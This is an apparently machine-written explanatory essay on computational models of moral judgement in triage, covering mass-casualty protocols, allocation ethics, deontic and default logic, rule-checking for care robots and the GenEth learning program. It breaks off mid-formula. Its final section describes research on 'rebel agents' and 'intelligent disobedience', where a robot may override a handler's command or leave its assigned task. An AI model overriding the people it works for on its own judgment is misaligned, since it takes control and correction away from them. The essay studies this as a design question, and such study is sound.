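# Computational models of moral judgement in high-stakes triage decisions

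## What does a triage decision ask of the person who makes it?

Triage means ranking people who need care by whom to treat first when there is not enough time, staff or supplies to treat everyone at once. Armies developed it for battle casualties, and ambulance crews, emergency departments and transplant programmes now use forms of it. Researchers have also tried to express these decisions as computational models, which are procedures a computer can run to turn a description of a situation into a judgement about what to do. Some are sets of rules, and others are planning programs, statistical models fitted to people's choices, or language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer in text). Whether any of them captures the judgement or only reproduces its result depends on what the judgement consists of, so this section begins with the human rescuer's task.

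### Sorting the injured

A crew with one patient tries to get the best outcome for that patient, but with thirty patients and four ambulances the goal becomes the best outcome for the greatest number. *Mass Casualty Triage* (2008), an American expert committee's proposal for a national guideline, treats this shift as the defining feature of such scenes.

Rescuers usually sort the living into four groups. *Triage during a mass casualty incident*, a US government training module from ASPR TRACIE, defines each group. Minimal patients, the "walking wounded", should survive with or without care. Delayed patients need care that can wait without lowering their chance of survival. Immediate patients need care now to have a good chance of survival. Expectant patients have little or no chance of survival with the resources available.

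START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) assigns a category through a fixed sequence of checks, as described by FPnotebook, a reference site for clinicians. The rescuer classes anyone who can walk as minimal and checks everyone else's breathing. If a patient is not breathing, the rescuer repositions the airway, then classes the patient as immediate if breathing starts and expectant if it does not. A patient who takes more than 30 breaths a minute is also immediate. If the rate is slower, the rescuer checks circulation by feeling for a pulse at the wrist or by pressing the skin to see whether the colour returns within two seconds. A patient with poor circulation is immediate. The rescuer gives the remaining patients a simple command and classes those who can follow it as delayed and those who cannot as immediate.

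None of these checks, including those used to classify a victim as expectant, depends on how much help is on the way. Yet CHEMM's *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, the US health department's text version, defines an expectant victim as one unlikely to survive given the injuries, the level of available care, or both.

SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment and/or transport), the committee's own proposal, takes available resources into account. The rescuer tells everyone who can walk to go to a certain place and asks the rest to wave. The rescuer then assesses people individually, starting with those who neither walk nor wave and anyone visibly bleeding heavily, followed by those who wave and then those who walk. Before assigning a category, the rescuer gives quick treatment that may save a life, such as stopping major bleeding or opening an airway. A patient who still does not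 breathe is classified as dead. For the others, the flowchart in Mayo Clinic's *SALT Mass Casualty Triage* has four questions: whether the patient obeys commands or moves purposefully, has a peripheral pulse, is breathing without distress, and has any major bleeding under control. If all four answers are yes, the patient is classified as minimal if the injuries are minor and delayed if they are not. If any answer is no, the rescuer answers one more question, "Likely to survive given current resources?", and classifies the patient as immediate if the answer is yes or expectant if it is no.

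A rescuer can count breaths, but that last question calls for a forecast about both the patient and the scene. Some answers are easy, such as for burns to 90 percent of the body, which EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, gives as an example of an expectant injury. Many others depend on the circumstances, and *Mass Casualty Triage* says that the meaning of "expectant" should change with the size of the incident, the resources and the rescuer's training. A first responder who feels unable to judge may tag the patient immediate and leave the decision to someone more experienced. Juntunen, a responder quoted in Mayo Clinic's *Mass casualty triage guidelines revised*, recalls meeting a patient in this state and having to move on to another "for whom we had resources".

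Neither START nor SALT ranks patients within a category, so a rescuer with two red-tagged patients and one ambulance cannot use either protocol to choose between them. The committee acknowledges this and adds that deciding whom to transport first, and how to use the available vehicles, needs separate work. Patients may also deteriorate or improve after they are tagged, so the rescuer has to keep revisiting earlier decisions.

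It is also hard to score a model against "correct" triage, since *Mass Casualty Triage* found no accepted measure of whether a triage decision in a real incident was right. After a 2002 train crash in the United States, researchers compared the START tags of 132 patients with how those patients eventually fared, and judged 64 tags right, 65 too urgent and 3 not urgent enough. An earlier synthesis of the evidence found that patient outcomes worsen almost linearly as overtriage rises. In the field test reported in *The Ten Second Triage Tool*, rescuers tagged 80.3% of simulated casualties correctly with that tool and 79.3% with the Major Incident Triage Tool, but there the exercise's designers had decided the correct categories. More recently, Suda, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Management of mass casualty incidents*, reviewed 25 newer studies for the German trauma guideline and concluded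 that no algorithm is demonstrably superior in all respects.

### Who comes first, and on what ground

Better medical knowledge would not be enough to decide whom to treat. As Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) write in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, "There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation." Biomedical facts determine a patient's prognosis, but deciding what to do about it is an ethical question. The three authors find eight simple principles in use for making that decision, which they sort into four groups. Lotteries and queues aim to treat people equally. Treating the sickest or the youngest first favours the worst off. Saving the most lives or the most life-years maximises benefit. The last two principles concern social usefulness. Instrumental value favours people who are expected to be useful, and reciprocity rewards past service.

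A hypothetical case with two patients shows how much these considerations can conflict. Only one surgical team is free, and the operation takes four hours. A 70-year-old woman, who donated a kidney to a stranger years ago, will die within an hour without surgery. With surgery, she has a 90% chance of survival and would live about 10 more years if she survived. A 20-year-old man, who arrived before her, will die within three hours without surgery. With surgery, he has a 50% chance of survival and would live about 60 more years if he survived.

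| Principle | What decides the matter here | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | 0.9 expected survivors against 0.5 | the woman |
| Save the most life-years | 0.9 × 10 = 9 years against 0.5 × 60 = 30 | the man |
| Sickest first | death in one hour against three | the woman |
| Youngest first | 70 years already lived against 20 | the man |
| First come, first served | he arrived earlier | the man |
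| Lottery | chance | either |
| Reciprocity | the donated kidney | the woman |
| Instrumental value | neither has a job on which other lives depend | no order |

The clinical facts in the example are the same in every row. Even the idea of helping the worst off can favour either patient, because the woman is worse off now and the man is worse off over a whole life. The conflict does not depend on the unusual details of this pair, since it also arises in a simpler case from Persad and colleagues. A rescuer can save either one 20-year-old with 60 years ahead or three 70-year-olds with 10 years each. The rescuer would save more lives by choosing the three, but more years of life by choosing the one, 60 rather than 30.

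Their own proposal combines principles. They reject queues because these favour the wealthy and well-connected. They also reject treating the sickest first, because it takes no account of how much good treatment will do or of people who will be just as ill later. They grant that treating the sickest first, as emergency rooms do, makes some sense where scarcity is temporary. Their "complete lives system" gives people between roughly 15 and 40 the best chance of treatment. It also takes account of prognosis and the number of lives saved, and uses a lottery to choose between near-equals.

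The philosopher John Harris disputes this in *Why Kill the Cabin Boy?* He holds that each person who wants to go on living loses the same thing by dying early, the rest of their life, whether they are 17 or 70. On that view the man's 60 years give him no stronger claim. The public does not seem to favour any single principle. Cookson and Dolan report in *Principles of justice in health care rationing* that people in small-group discussions about four hypothetical patients appeared to support a mixture of need, maximising and egalitarian rules.

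A mixture of principles needs weights, but Persad and colleagues do not specify how much weight life-years should get relative to youth. They call their system "not an algorithm, but a framework" and accept that reasonable societies may apply it differently. Anyone who turns the framework into a running program has to choose the weights, which is a moral decision.

### The courier case

Disaster protocols assume that all the casualties are at one scene at one time, but in many hard decisions they are not. Suppose a medic is driving blood to a named patient. The hospital needs it in 40 minutes and the drive takes 25. The medic comes across an injured stranger beside the road. In version A, treating the stranger takes 10 minutes, so the blood arrives at minute 35, five minutes early. In version B, treatment takes 20 minutes, so the blood arrives at minute 45, five minutes late.

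The medic must first notice that there is a decision to make, because helping the stranger is not part of the assigned task. From a moving car, the medic has to spot a person on the ground, recognise that the person is hurt rather than resting, and see whether anyone else is there to help. Philosophers and psychologists use the term "moral sensitivity" for the ability to notice such facts without being prompted. It is one part of a broader situational understanding, which means knowing what is happening, what matters, what is still unknown and how the situation may change. Real responders rely on something similar, since *Qualitative Analysis of Surveyed Emergency Responders* describes first-contact triage as partly ad hoc reaction and partly a product of situational awareness.

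Next, the medic has to estimate every number in the case. The figure of 10 minutes, for example, comes from a quick look at a wound. The margin is five minutes in both versions, so a treatment that overruns by six minutes makes the delivery late in version A, and a clear road that saves six minutes makes version B feasible. The medic also has to guess what happens to the stranger without help, how soon an ambulance could come, and how strict the 40-minute limit is. A deadline may mark the moment when the patient dies, or it may just as well be a surgeon's preferred starting time with spare time built in.

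The medic can find out some of this by telephone. A call to the emergency number may bring another crew to the stranger. A call to the hospital may reveal a second source of blood, or a patient stable enough to wait. If the hospital can give ten more minutes, the limit moves to minute 50, and in version B the medic treats the stranger and delivers the blood on time. The medic might also stop a major bleed and leave the rest to the ambulance. A case written as a bare choice between stopping and driving on leaves out these options, so a model tested on that version does not have to generate them.

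The medic faces a conflict of obligations in the strict sense only when the calls have failed. In such a conflict, each of two actions is required but the medic cannot do both. Version A only resembles one, provided the estimates hold. In version B the medic must weigh two claims. The hospital patient is relying on a delivery the medic agreed to make, and the stranger has nobody else to help. Each claim is what W. D. Ross called a prima facie duty, a real obligation that a weightier one can override. The allocation principles help less here than in the operating theatre, because the medic may not know either person's age or prognosis, and none of the eight takes promises into account. The most important considerations are probably how bad a five-minute delay would be for the patient and how bad going untreated would be for the stranger, and the medic knows both only roughly.

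### What a model could represent

In *Computational ethics* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues argue that researchers should state theories of moral judgement as algorithms that turn a specific input into a precise output, such as a verdict. They take inspiration from David Marr, who studied vision in this way and helped to make machine vision possible. Marr's distinction between what a system computes and how it computes it is especially useful here.

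Suppose three medics all stop in version A and drive on in version B, but decide using different methods. The first calculates whether the blood can still arrive in time and stops if it can. The second copies what senior colleagues did on similar roads. The third compares what each person stands to lose, and in version B judges the risk to the hospital patient to be greater. Now suppose the hospital reports that its patient can safely wait five minutes past the limit, while the stranger is bleeding to death. The third medic now stops in version B. The first still drives on unless someone changes the deadline in the calculation, and the second's choice depends on whether a colleague ever faced such a case.

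The literature on scarce care has an example of the same gap. The disability-adjusted life-year, a measure of the burden of disease, originally gave extra weight to the years of young adults, which produced priorities much like those of the complete lives system. Defenders of the weighting appealed to young adults' usefulness to society, while Persad and colleagues appeal to fairness towards people who have had less life. They point out that the usefulness argument would equally justify extra weight for the economically productive. Someone who saw only the two priority curves could not tell which argument lay behind each.

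A triage model may have any of three targets. The first is the clinical facts, such as the chance that a patient with a given pulse and breathing rate will survive. The Sacco Triage Method, a proprietary program that *Mass Casualty Triage* reviews, works largely from such facts, calculating a numerical priority from physiology and available resources. In its developers' simulations, it was predicted to save more people than START, but the same experts helped both to build the rule and to validate it. The second target is the verdict, the choice that a clinician or a member of the public would make. The third is the reasons for that choice and the understanding of the situation behind them. Success at one target is weak evidence of success at another. A model could forecast survival perfectly without helping anyone choose among the principles in the table above, or forecast verdicts perfectly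 without distinguishing between the three medics.

Anyone building a model from people's verdicts has to decide whose verdicts to copy and whether they deserve copying. Awad and colleagues separate descriptive ethics, the study of what people judge to be right, from normative ethics, the study of what is right. The two can conflict. A German commission on self-driving cars ruled out using victims' ages to decide whom to save, while surveys found the public typically willing to spare the young over the old. Clinicians' decisions are not a simple standard either. Awad and colleagues observe that in a surge of patients, doctors often follow implicit principles that vary from one doctor to the next, and that these principles may be inconsistent and doctors may be unaware of them. An algorithm trained on their decisions could reveal those hidden factors, but people would still have to decide which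 were sound criteria and which were biases.

Awad and colleagues think that learning from human choices can partly align a machine with human values in familiar cases. They expect this approach to fail in new situations where no closely similar judgements exist, such as an outbreak of an unknown disease. They argue that a machine may then need the principles and processes of moral reasoning themselves, in a form it can run.

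## Can competing duties be written as rules for a machine?

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross discusses a case much like the courier's. A man has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but by breaking the appointment he could prevent a serious accident or help its victims. Ross thinks he would be justified in breaking it because his duty to help outweighs his duty to keep the promise, though both are real duties.

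Ross called these prima facie duties, but apologised for the name because it suggests that they only look like duties at first sight. Many philosophers now prefer "pro tanto", meaning "to that extent". Such a duty keeps some force even when another outweighs it, so Ross expects the man to feel some compunction and to make it up to his friend. His provisional list covers keeping promises, making amends for past wrongs, returning favours, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not harming others. In the courier case, keeping a promise conflicts with helping others.

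Ross gave no fixed ranking of these duties, though he thought that not harming people is generally a stricter duty than helping them, and he gave promises considerable weight. In one of his examples, keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. Ross thought that only a much larger difference would justify breaking the promise, but he did not say how much larger. A trivial promise gives way to helping at a road accident, but a promise to deliver blood may not, so no fixed ranking of promises against helping could cover both cases. Someone has to judge each case on its details, and may get it wrong. Ross therefore gives a programmer a list of relevant duties but no procedure for weighing them.

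### The logic of "ought"

An obvious place to look for that procedure is deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation. Its standard version writes "it ought to be that A" as O(A), and counts O(A) as true when A holds in all of the best worlds that are possible in the circumstances. Three rules follow from that definition:

- **Joining:** from O(A) and O(B), infer O(A and B).
- **Inheritance:** if A guarantees B, then from O(A), infer O(B).
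- **Consistency:** O(A) and O(not A) are never both true.

In version B of the courier case, the medic has 15 minutes to spare and treatment takes 20. The reasoning then goes wrong in a few steps:

1. The medic ought to deliver the blood on time: O(deliver).
2. The medic ought to treat the stranger: O(treat).
3. By joining, the medic ought to do both: O(deliver and treat).
4. Treating the stranger guarantees a late delivery, so no possible world contains both.
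5. By inheritance, step 2 now gives O(not deliver), which contradicts step 1.

Standard deontic logic therefore cannot represent the medic's conflict. It implies that one of the two obligations never existed, which Ross denied. Entering both into a program anyway is worse, because any statement follows from a contradiction in classical logic, and the program could derive that the medic ought to do something absurd or harmful.

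Some philosophers, including Bernard Williams, have proposed dropping the joining rule. The medic then no longer has an obligation to do the impossible, but step 5 still conflicts with step 1, because it does not depend on the joining rule, unless the consistency rule is dropped too. Dropping the joining rule also blocks reasoning that people need. Suppose the medic ought either to deliver the blood or to arrange a substitute, and then learns that the blood is contaminated and ought not to be delivered. The medic ought to arrange a substitute, but deriving that conclusion from the two obligations requires the joining rule.

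The inheritance rule causes trouble even when there is only one duty. Arthur Prior published the problem in 1958, and logicians call it the Good Samaritan paradox. Suppose the medic ought to treat the injured stranger. "The medic treats the injured stranger" implies "the stranger is injured", so by the inheritance rule, the stranger ought to be injured. Nobody accepts this conclusion, and the usual response is to separate the circumstances from the action, so that the duty becomes "given that the stranger is injured, the medic ought to provide treatment".

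A conditional duty such as "given an injured person, treat them" still applies when an ambulance crew is already treating the person, because the person is still injured. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts are added. The medic needs a way of reasoning in which new facts can cancel an old conclusion.

### Default rules and their priorities

The philosopher John Horty offers one in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). A default rule supports a conclusion unless something stops it. "Birds fly" is the textbook example, since a person who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, and withdraws the conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Horty treats reasons for action in the same way. The courier case needs two defaults:

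- **Deliver:** if the medic is carrying blood that a patient needs by a deadline, deliver it on time.
- **Treat:** if an injured person is nearby and nobody else can help, treat that person.

Roughly, the reasoner collects the facts, finds the defaults whose conditions hold, discards any that a higher-priority default contradicts, and accepts as many of the rest as are consistent with one another. In version A, both conditions hold and the facts allow both actions, so the medic should treat the stranger and deliver the blood. In version B, the facts rule out doing both, so the medic stops if Treat has priority and drives on if Deliver does.

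If neither duty has priority, the procedure produces two acceptable answers, one containing "deliver" and the other containing "treat". Horty describes two ways to read "ought" here. On the first, the medic ought to deliver and ought to treat, but it does not follow that the medic ought to do both, so the dilemma is real but involves no contradiction. On the second, only what holds in every acceptable answer is obligatory, so the medic ought to do one or the other. Doing neither is wrong on both readings.

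Horty also lets the priorities depend on the facts. A further default could give Treat priority over Deliver when the hospital patient can safely wait and the stranger is bleeding to death. Another could exclude Deliver from consideration, rather than outweigh it, if the hospital has cancelled the order. With these additions, the rules reproduce the choices of a medic who compares what each person stands to lose, at least in the situations that somebody has written down.

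Horty's logic works out what follows from a set of priorities among defaults, and can derive some priorities from others, but people have to supply the initial ones. A priority also records only which of two defaults is stronger, not how much stronger it is. Five minutes' delay and fifty minutes' delay therefore need separate rules, as does any case in which two weak claims together outweigh a strong one. Ross's example of 1,000 units of good against 1,001 is hard to express in this form unless someone first decides where the threshold lies.

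### A robot with no priorities

A robot experiment shows what can happen when a machine has to act on two equal claims with no ranking between them. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, used small wheeled robots in an arena with a virtual hole in the floor. One, the A-robot (named after Isaac Asimov), had a simulator that tested about 30 possible next moves every half second and predicted what would happen to each robot over the next ten seconds. The others, called H-robots, stood in for humans and could not detect the hole.

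The A-robot followed a short rule. If all its moves left the "human" equally safe, it chose a move that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the move that left the human least unsafe. With one H-robot heading for the hole, the A-robot left its own route, headed the other robot off and then resumed its journey, and it succeeded in every run. (The next section takes up machines that leave a task to help someone.)

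The researchers then sent two H-robots towards the hole from equal distances. Winfield reports in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) that, in 33 runs, the A-robot rescued both 3 times, one 16 times and neither 14 times (42%), although he says there was clearly time to rescue one.

The videos showed the A-robot starting towards one H-robot, turning towards the other almost at once, and losing the time it needed to reach either. Winfield and colleagues explain that the simulator's results favoured neither H-robot. The controller was also "stateless", meaning it kept no record of its past actions, so nothing held the A-robot to a rescue it had begun. Even the successes owed a lot to chance. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the simulator sometimes predicted danger for one H-robot slightly earlier, and the A-robot went to that one.

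A tie-breaking rule would probably have prevented most of the 14 failures. Even tossing a coin and sticking to the result would do, as would finishing any rescue already begun. But a robot that never reconsiders would keep going towards someone who no longer needs help, which is why triage protocols have rescuers keep revisiting their decisions. A workable rule would have to specify how large a change justifies switching.

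A tie-breaker would not tell the robot whom it *should* save either. Winfield left such a rule out partly because he wanted to test a balanced dilemma and partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. A coin toss may be fair when two people have equal claims, and Persad and colleagues would use a lottery between near-equals. The courier case is different because a promise to one patient and another person's urgent need are different kinds of claim, and the lack of a ranking between them does not make them equal.

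The A-robot could not have represented the promise. It scored its possible moves by progress towards its own goal and by the danger to each robot, and those scores did not include commitments to anyone. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield observes that a consequentialist robot is feasible to build because a simulation can estimate consequences, but that it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties.

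### Asking people to write the priorities

Researchers working on care robots have tried to write such duties as rules. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, consider a robot that offers medicine to a patient, who refuses it. Respect for the patient's autonomy is a reason to accept the refusal, but preventing harm is a reason not to. They write each rule in the form "when A then B unless C" and call the exception a "defeater".

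The example has two rules, each with one defeater. If the medicine is critical, such as insulin, the robot gives it and calls for support within one minute. If the need is less urgent, it has two hours instead. If the medicine is not critical, such as a vitamin tablet, the robot accepts the refusal and adds it to a count. If the count has reached ten, it calls for support instead.

These rules let harm prevention override autonomy whenever the medicine is critical. That is a large moral decision, since many legal systems let a competent adult refuse even life-saving treatment. Townsend and colleagues do not claim that their ranking is correct. They leave the decision to stakeholders such as clinicians, carers and patients, and the robot carries it out. To make the choice fairer, they suggest that stakeholders use John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and choose as if they did not know whether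 they would be the patient. However, the medication example is only an illustration, and the paper leaves the collection of stakeholders' views to future work.

Translating a decision into code can also change it. The English version applies the two-hour allowance to critical medicine of "moderate" or "low" urgency, but the code applies it only when the urgency is below medium. A medicine of medium urgency therefore falls under the two-hour rule in English and the one-minute rule in the code. The error is easy to correct, but it occurs in a published example with only two coded rules.

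Software can find some mistakes of this sort before anyone uses the robot. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for checking such rules, using the example of a home-care robot. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless the person does not agree, in which case it must *not* call for four minutes.

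Suppose a man falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off 30 seconds later. The fire rule requires the robot to call within two and a half minutes of the fall, but the fall rule forbids it to call until four minutes after the fall, so the robot cannot obey both. A model checker, a program that searches through possible sequences of events, finds this conflict by comparing the rules in pairs.

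Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, so that the robot can wait it out and still make the call on time. But this also weakens the refusal of everyone who falls when there is no fire, because the robot then has to hold off for only one minute instead of four. Giving the fire rule priority would avoid this problem, and they do treat the smoke alarm as the higher-priority trigger when they describe how the finished robot should run. Both repairs remove the contradiction, so checking for consistency is not enough to choose between them.

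A different tool checks the whole set of rules against the robot's purpose and finds a more serious fault. The fall rule forbids the robot from calling for help unless the person agrees. An unconscious person cannot agree, so the robot must not call for help for someone lying unresponsive on the floor. The repair limits the ban to responsive people who do not agree, which requires the robot to ask whether the person is all right and detect whether they answer, a new ability. The tool can find this fault only because someone has already specified that the robot should be able to summon help for an unresponsive person.

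The same methods could be useful for the courier. Given the rules "deliver within 40 minutes" and "treat any injured person who has no other help", a checker could show before anyone sets out that some journeys make it impossible to obey both. The people who wrote the rules could then discuss which should take priority, but they would still have to decide this themselves for every kind of journey they could think of.

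### Learning a principle from judged cases

People often find it easier to judge a case than to state the principle behind their judgement. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built a program called GenEth that uses this (Anderson and Anderson, 2014). Ethicists supply cases and say which of two actions is better in each, and the program looks for a principle that fits their answers.

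An ethicist first scores how far each action satisfies or violates each relevant duty, using positive numbers for satisfaction and negative ones for violation. The program then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's. Two of the Andersons' cases concern a car that can take control from its driver. In Case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane, so the car should leave the driver in control. In Case 2, the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, so the car should take over.

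| | Preventing a collision | Staying in lane | Respecting the driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, better action: leave the driver in control | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Case 1, worse action: take control | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Case 1, difference** | **0** | **0** | **2** |
| Case 2, better action: take control | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Case 2, worse action: leave the driver in control | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Case 2, difference** | **0** | **2** | **−2** |

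The program also reverses each difference to make an example of what the principle must reject, here (0, 0, −2) and (0, −2, 2). It starts with a principle so loose that it accepts everything: each difference need only be at least −2, the lowest possible value. It then raises these minimum values until the principle rejects the reversed examples. If this also shuts out one of the correct examples, the program adds an alternative condition to let it back in. From these two cases it learns that one action is preferable to another if either of these conditions holds:

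- its difference on staying in lane is at least −1 and its difference on autonomy is at least −1; or
- its difference on staying in lane is at least 1.

Case 1 meets the first condition, since 0 and 2 are both at least −1. Case 2 fails the first condition because of the −2 on autonomy, but meets the second because of the 2 on staying in lane. Both reversed examples fail both conditions. The principle therefore fits all the evidence so far, but it is still very loose. If two actions score the same on every duty, all the differences are 0, and each action counts as preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson show the same problem with a single duty in *GENETH*, an earlier account of the program. They call verdicts on untested cases provisional, and further cases tighten the principle.

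The program can also show the ethicist that a description is too crude. In one case from the earlier account, a patient refused a medicine that would bring a small benefit, and the ethicist decided that the robot should not notify anyone. In another, the benefit would have been considerable, and the ethicist decided that the robot should notify someone. The two cases had the same scores, so the program flagged a contradiction, which the ethicist resolved by widening the scale for benefit from 1 to 2. A later case, in which the patient gave no answer, clashed with an earlier one until the ethicist added a new feature, interaction with the patient. Calinescu and colleagues found much the same exception in the rule about falls.

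The Andersons chose this method over giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the results because they had proved in earlier work that such weights could not capture the relationships between duties in their cases. The learned principle is easy to inspect, and a user can trace each condition back to the cases that produced it. The Agent-Deed-Consequence model, discussed in a later section, also divides a situation into parts that people evaluate separately.

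To test the results, the Andersons asked five ethicists 28 questions from four areas, including search and rescue. The ethicists' answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 instances, or 88%, and the majority agreed with it on every question. However, the test favoured the program, because about 60% of the questions were cases it had learned from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with it every time. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. Disagreement was most common over whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment, which is the question closest to ordinary medical ethics.

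The program also depends on someone else to work out the scores. The Andersons leave time and probability to other parts of the system, outside the principle. *Robot Be Good*, their article in Scientific American, describes a medication robot whose overseer, typically a doctor, enters the greatest harm that missing a dose could cause and how long that harm would take to occur. Nobody gives the medic on the road such numbers. Most of the difficulty in the courier case lies in estimating how long treatment will take and how much five minutes matters to the hospital patient, and the method can be applied only after someone has made those estimates.

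Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to relying on ethicists' intuitions. They cite evidence that professionals' moral intuitions are no more reliable than other people's, but concede in a footnote that the review they cite compared ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and did not test their intuitions directly. Their stronger argument is against the Andersons' view that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. They reply that a machine may have no neutral option, since not choosing is also a choice. For example, a self-driving blood courier that referred the question to a human would still be moving or standing still while it waited.

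Hooker and Kim also question the scoring of autonomy. Suppose a company could benefit 10,000 shareholders by one unit each if it sent an innocent manager to prison. A program that adds up scores would need to count the violation of her autonomy as −10,001 to forbid this, but with one shareholder −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people would profit. The objection is strongest against adding scores together, and the Andersons' minimum values could in principle block the action however large the benefit. But an ethicist would still have to supply a case that set the right minimum.

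Hooker and Kim would instead derive rules from consistency. An agent must be able to believe that its reasons for acting would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Theft fails this test, because shops would lock up their goods if everyone who could get away with stealing did so. The courier's choice is harder to settle with this test. Medics could all stop for dying strangers or all complete urgent deliveries, and neither policy would obviously undermine the reasons for it. The test gives a necessary condition for acting rightly, and both options may well meet it.

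### When a reason changes sides

Default rules and the Andersons' program both depend on someone being able to state in general terms what counts for or against an action. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that anyone can. In his view, called particularism, a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. In one of his examples, I have borrowed a book from you, which is normally a reason to return it to you. If I then discover that you stole it from the library, Dancy says I no longer have any reason to return it to you, rather than a reason that is outweighed by a stronger one.

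Ross would disagree, since he thought a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when something else outweighs it. The courier case is compatible with both views. Suppose the medic sees someone kneeling beside the stranger. Ordinarily that is a reason to drive on, because help has arrived. If the person kneeling is the attacker, the same fact is a reason to stop. A follower of Ross can answer that the kneeling figure is only evidence of whether the stranger has help, and that this real moral feature counts the same way in both cases. That answer is often available, but it makes the list of real features much harder to write, and a robot's sensors detect kneeling figures more easily than help.

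Dancy's objection applies to the Andersons' program because it treats each feature as something to increase or something to reduce, and its principles set only minimum values. Satisfying a duty more fully can therefore never make an action less preferable. If a feature counts for an action in one case and against it in another, the program cannot represent this until an ethicist splits the feature in two, for example into "help from a rescuer" and "interference from an attacker".

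A separate objection, which Townsend and colleagues take from Shelly Kagan, concerns adding scores together. Kagan argued that how much one factor matters morally can depend on which others are present, so their combined importance is not a sum of separate contributions. Someone could accept this and still think that each factor always counts for an action or always counts against it.

Default rules more easily handle reasons that favour an act in one case and count against it in another. Horty answers Dancy directly by showing that a default can stop applying in special circumstances and that another can support the opposite conclusion. For the borrowed book, one rule is "return what you borrow to the lender", and a further rule sets it aside if the lender stole the item. The rules remain general even though the reasons vary from case to case, which seems a good reply to anyone who infers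 from changing reasons alone that there can be no moral principles.

Dancy can still ask whether the list of exceptions ever ends, because the logic does not guarantee that it does. Townsend and colleagues admit that their method provides a place to add new defeaters but cannot ensure that people have found them all. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and they list when a set of rules is "sufficient" among the unsolved problems.

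How much this matters probably depends on how narrow the machine's job is. A robot that dispenses a few medicines in one home will meet few kinds of situation, and its owners can add exceptions as they turn up, provided the early mistakes are not fatal. A robot medic driving on public roads may come across a stranger who refuses treatment, a crash staged by thieves, or a second casualty hidden behind the first. Someone could write a sensible rule for each of these situations, but only after thinking of the situation, and the rule would work only if the machine could recognise it.

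## When should a machine leave its assigned task to treat an injured person?

A robot courier is assigned to deliver blood, and its orders do not mention injured strangers. Its designers must decide whether it may ever depart from those orders and, if so, under what conditions.

Researchers use the term "rebel agent" for a machine that may leave its assigned task to treat an injured person. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) traces the term to a 2014 paper on video-game characters, which might refuse a player's order to steal if their role was to be good. A related idea is "intelligent disobedience", and the usual example is a guide dog that will not step into the road when a car is coming. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) breaks such a decision into steps. The dog, or a robot in its place, always aims to keep its handler safe. It works out the handler's current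 goal and how the handler plans to achieve it, then checks whether the plan conflicts with that goal or with the handler's safety. If it does, the robot can propose another plan, ask for clarification or override the command.

A guide dog disobeys its handler for the handler's own good. The case of a medical courier delivering blood is harder, because stopping to treat a stranger may harm the patient waiting for the delivery.

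*R-HTN* tests a kind of disobedience similar to a guide dog's. Its simulated drones had to reach five assigned destinations while avoiding hazardous "red zones", where a single step used 20 of a drone's 38 energy points. Some drones ignored the zones, some stopped at the edge and waited for a new order, and some looked for a way round. The drones that looked for a way round reached an average of 4 to 4.5 destinations, compared with 2 to 3 for those that ignored the zones and 2 to 2.5 for those that stopped. Leaving the expected route therefore usually helped a drone carry out its order. However, when two prohibitions applied at once, the program chose between them arbitrarily, so it had no real method for resolving conflicts between obligations.

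### Five agents on a rescue grid

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo simulate such conflicts in *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, with one rescue vehicle, five victims and a safe haven in the lower right corner. The user assigns the vehicle one victim to rescue. The vehicle moves one cell at a time, loads a victim instantly on arrival and can carry two. It cannot rescue a victim who is still waiting after 45 time units. Five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells represent dangers such as fire or flooding. The vehicle can drive through them, but every move into a hazard cell breaks a rule.

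All five agents use the same planner, which divides the assigned rescue into small steps and carries them out one by one. They differ only in when they may rewrite the remaining steps:

- The amoral agent goes straight to the assigned victim and ignores both hazards and other victims.
- The utilitarian agent, named after the theory that judges actions by their total consequences, also picks up other victims when this raises a numerical score.
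- The deontic agent, named after theories based on duties, goes only to the assigned victim but keeps out of hazards.
- The utilitarian-deontic agent picks up others and keeps out of hazards.
- The dutiful agent does the same, but makes a detour only if it can still complete the assigned rescue afterwards. This extra condition is commitment preservation.

The score for a state of the simulation is:

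U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

"Rescued" counts victims delivered to the safe haven, and "carrying" counts those on board. When an agent notices another victim within five cells, it compares the present state, s, with a projected state, s′, in which it has driven to that victim, v, and picked them up. The utilitarian agent goes if U(s′) is greater than U(s). The other two have stricter acceptance conditions:

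- **Utilitarian-deontic:** Allowed(s, v) and U(s′) > U(s)
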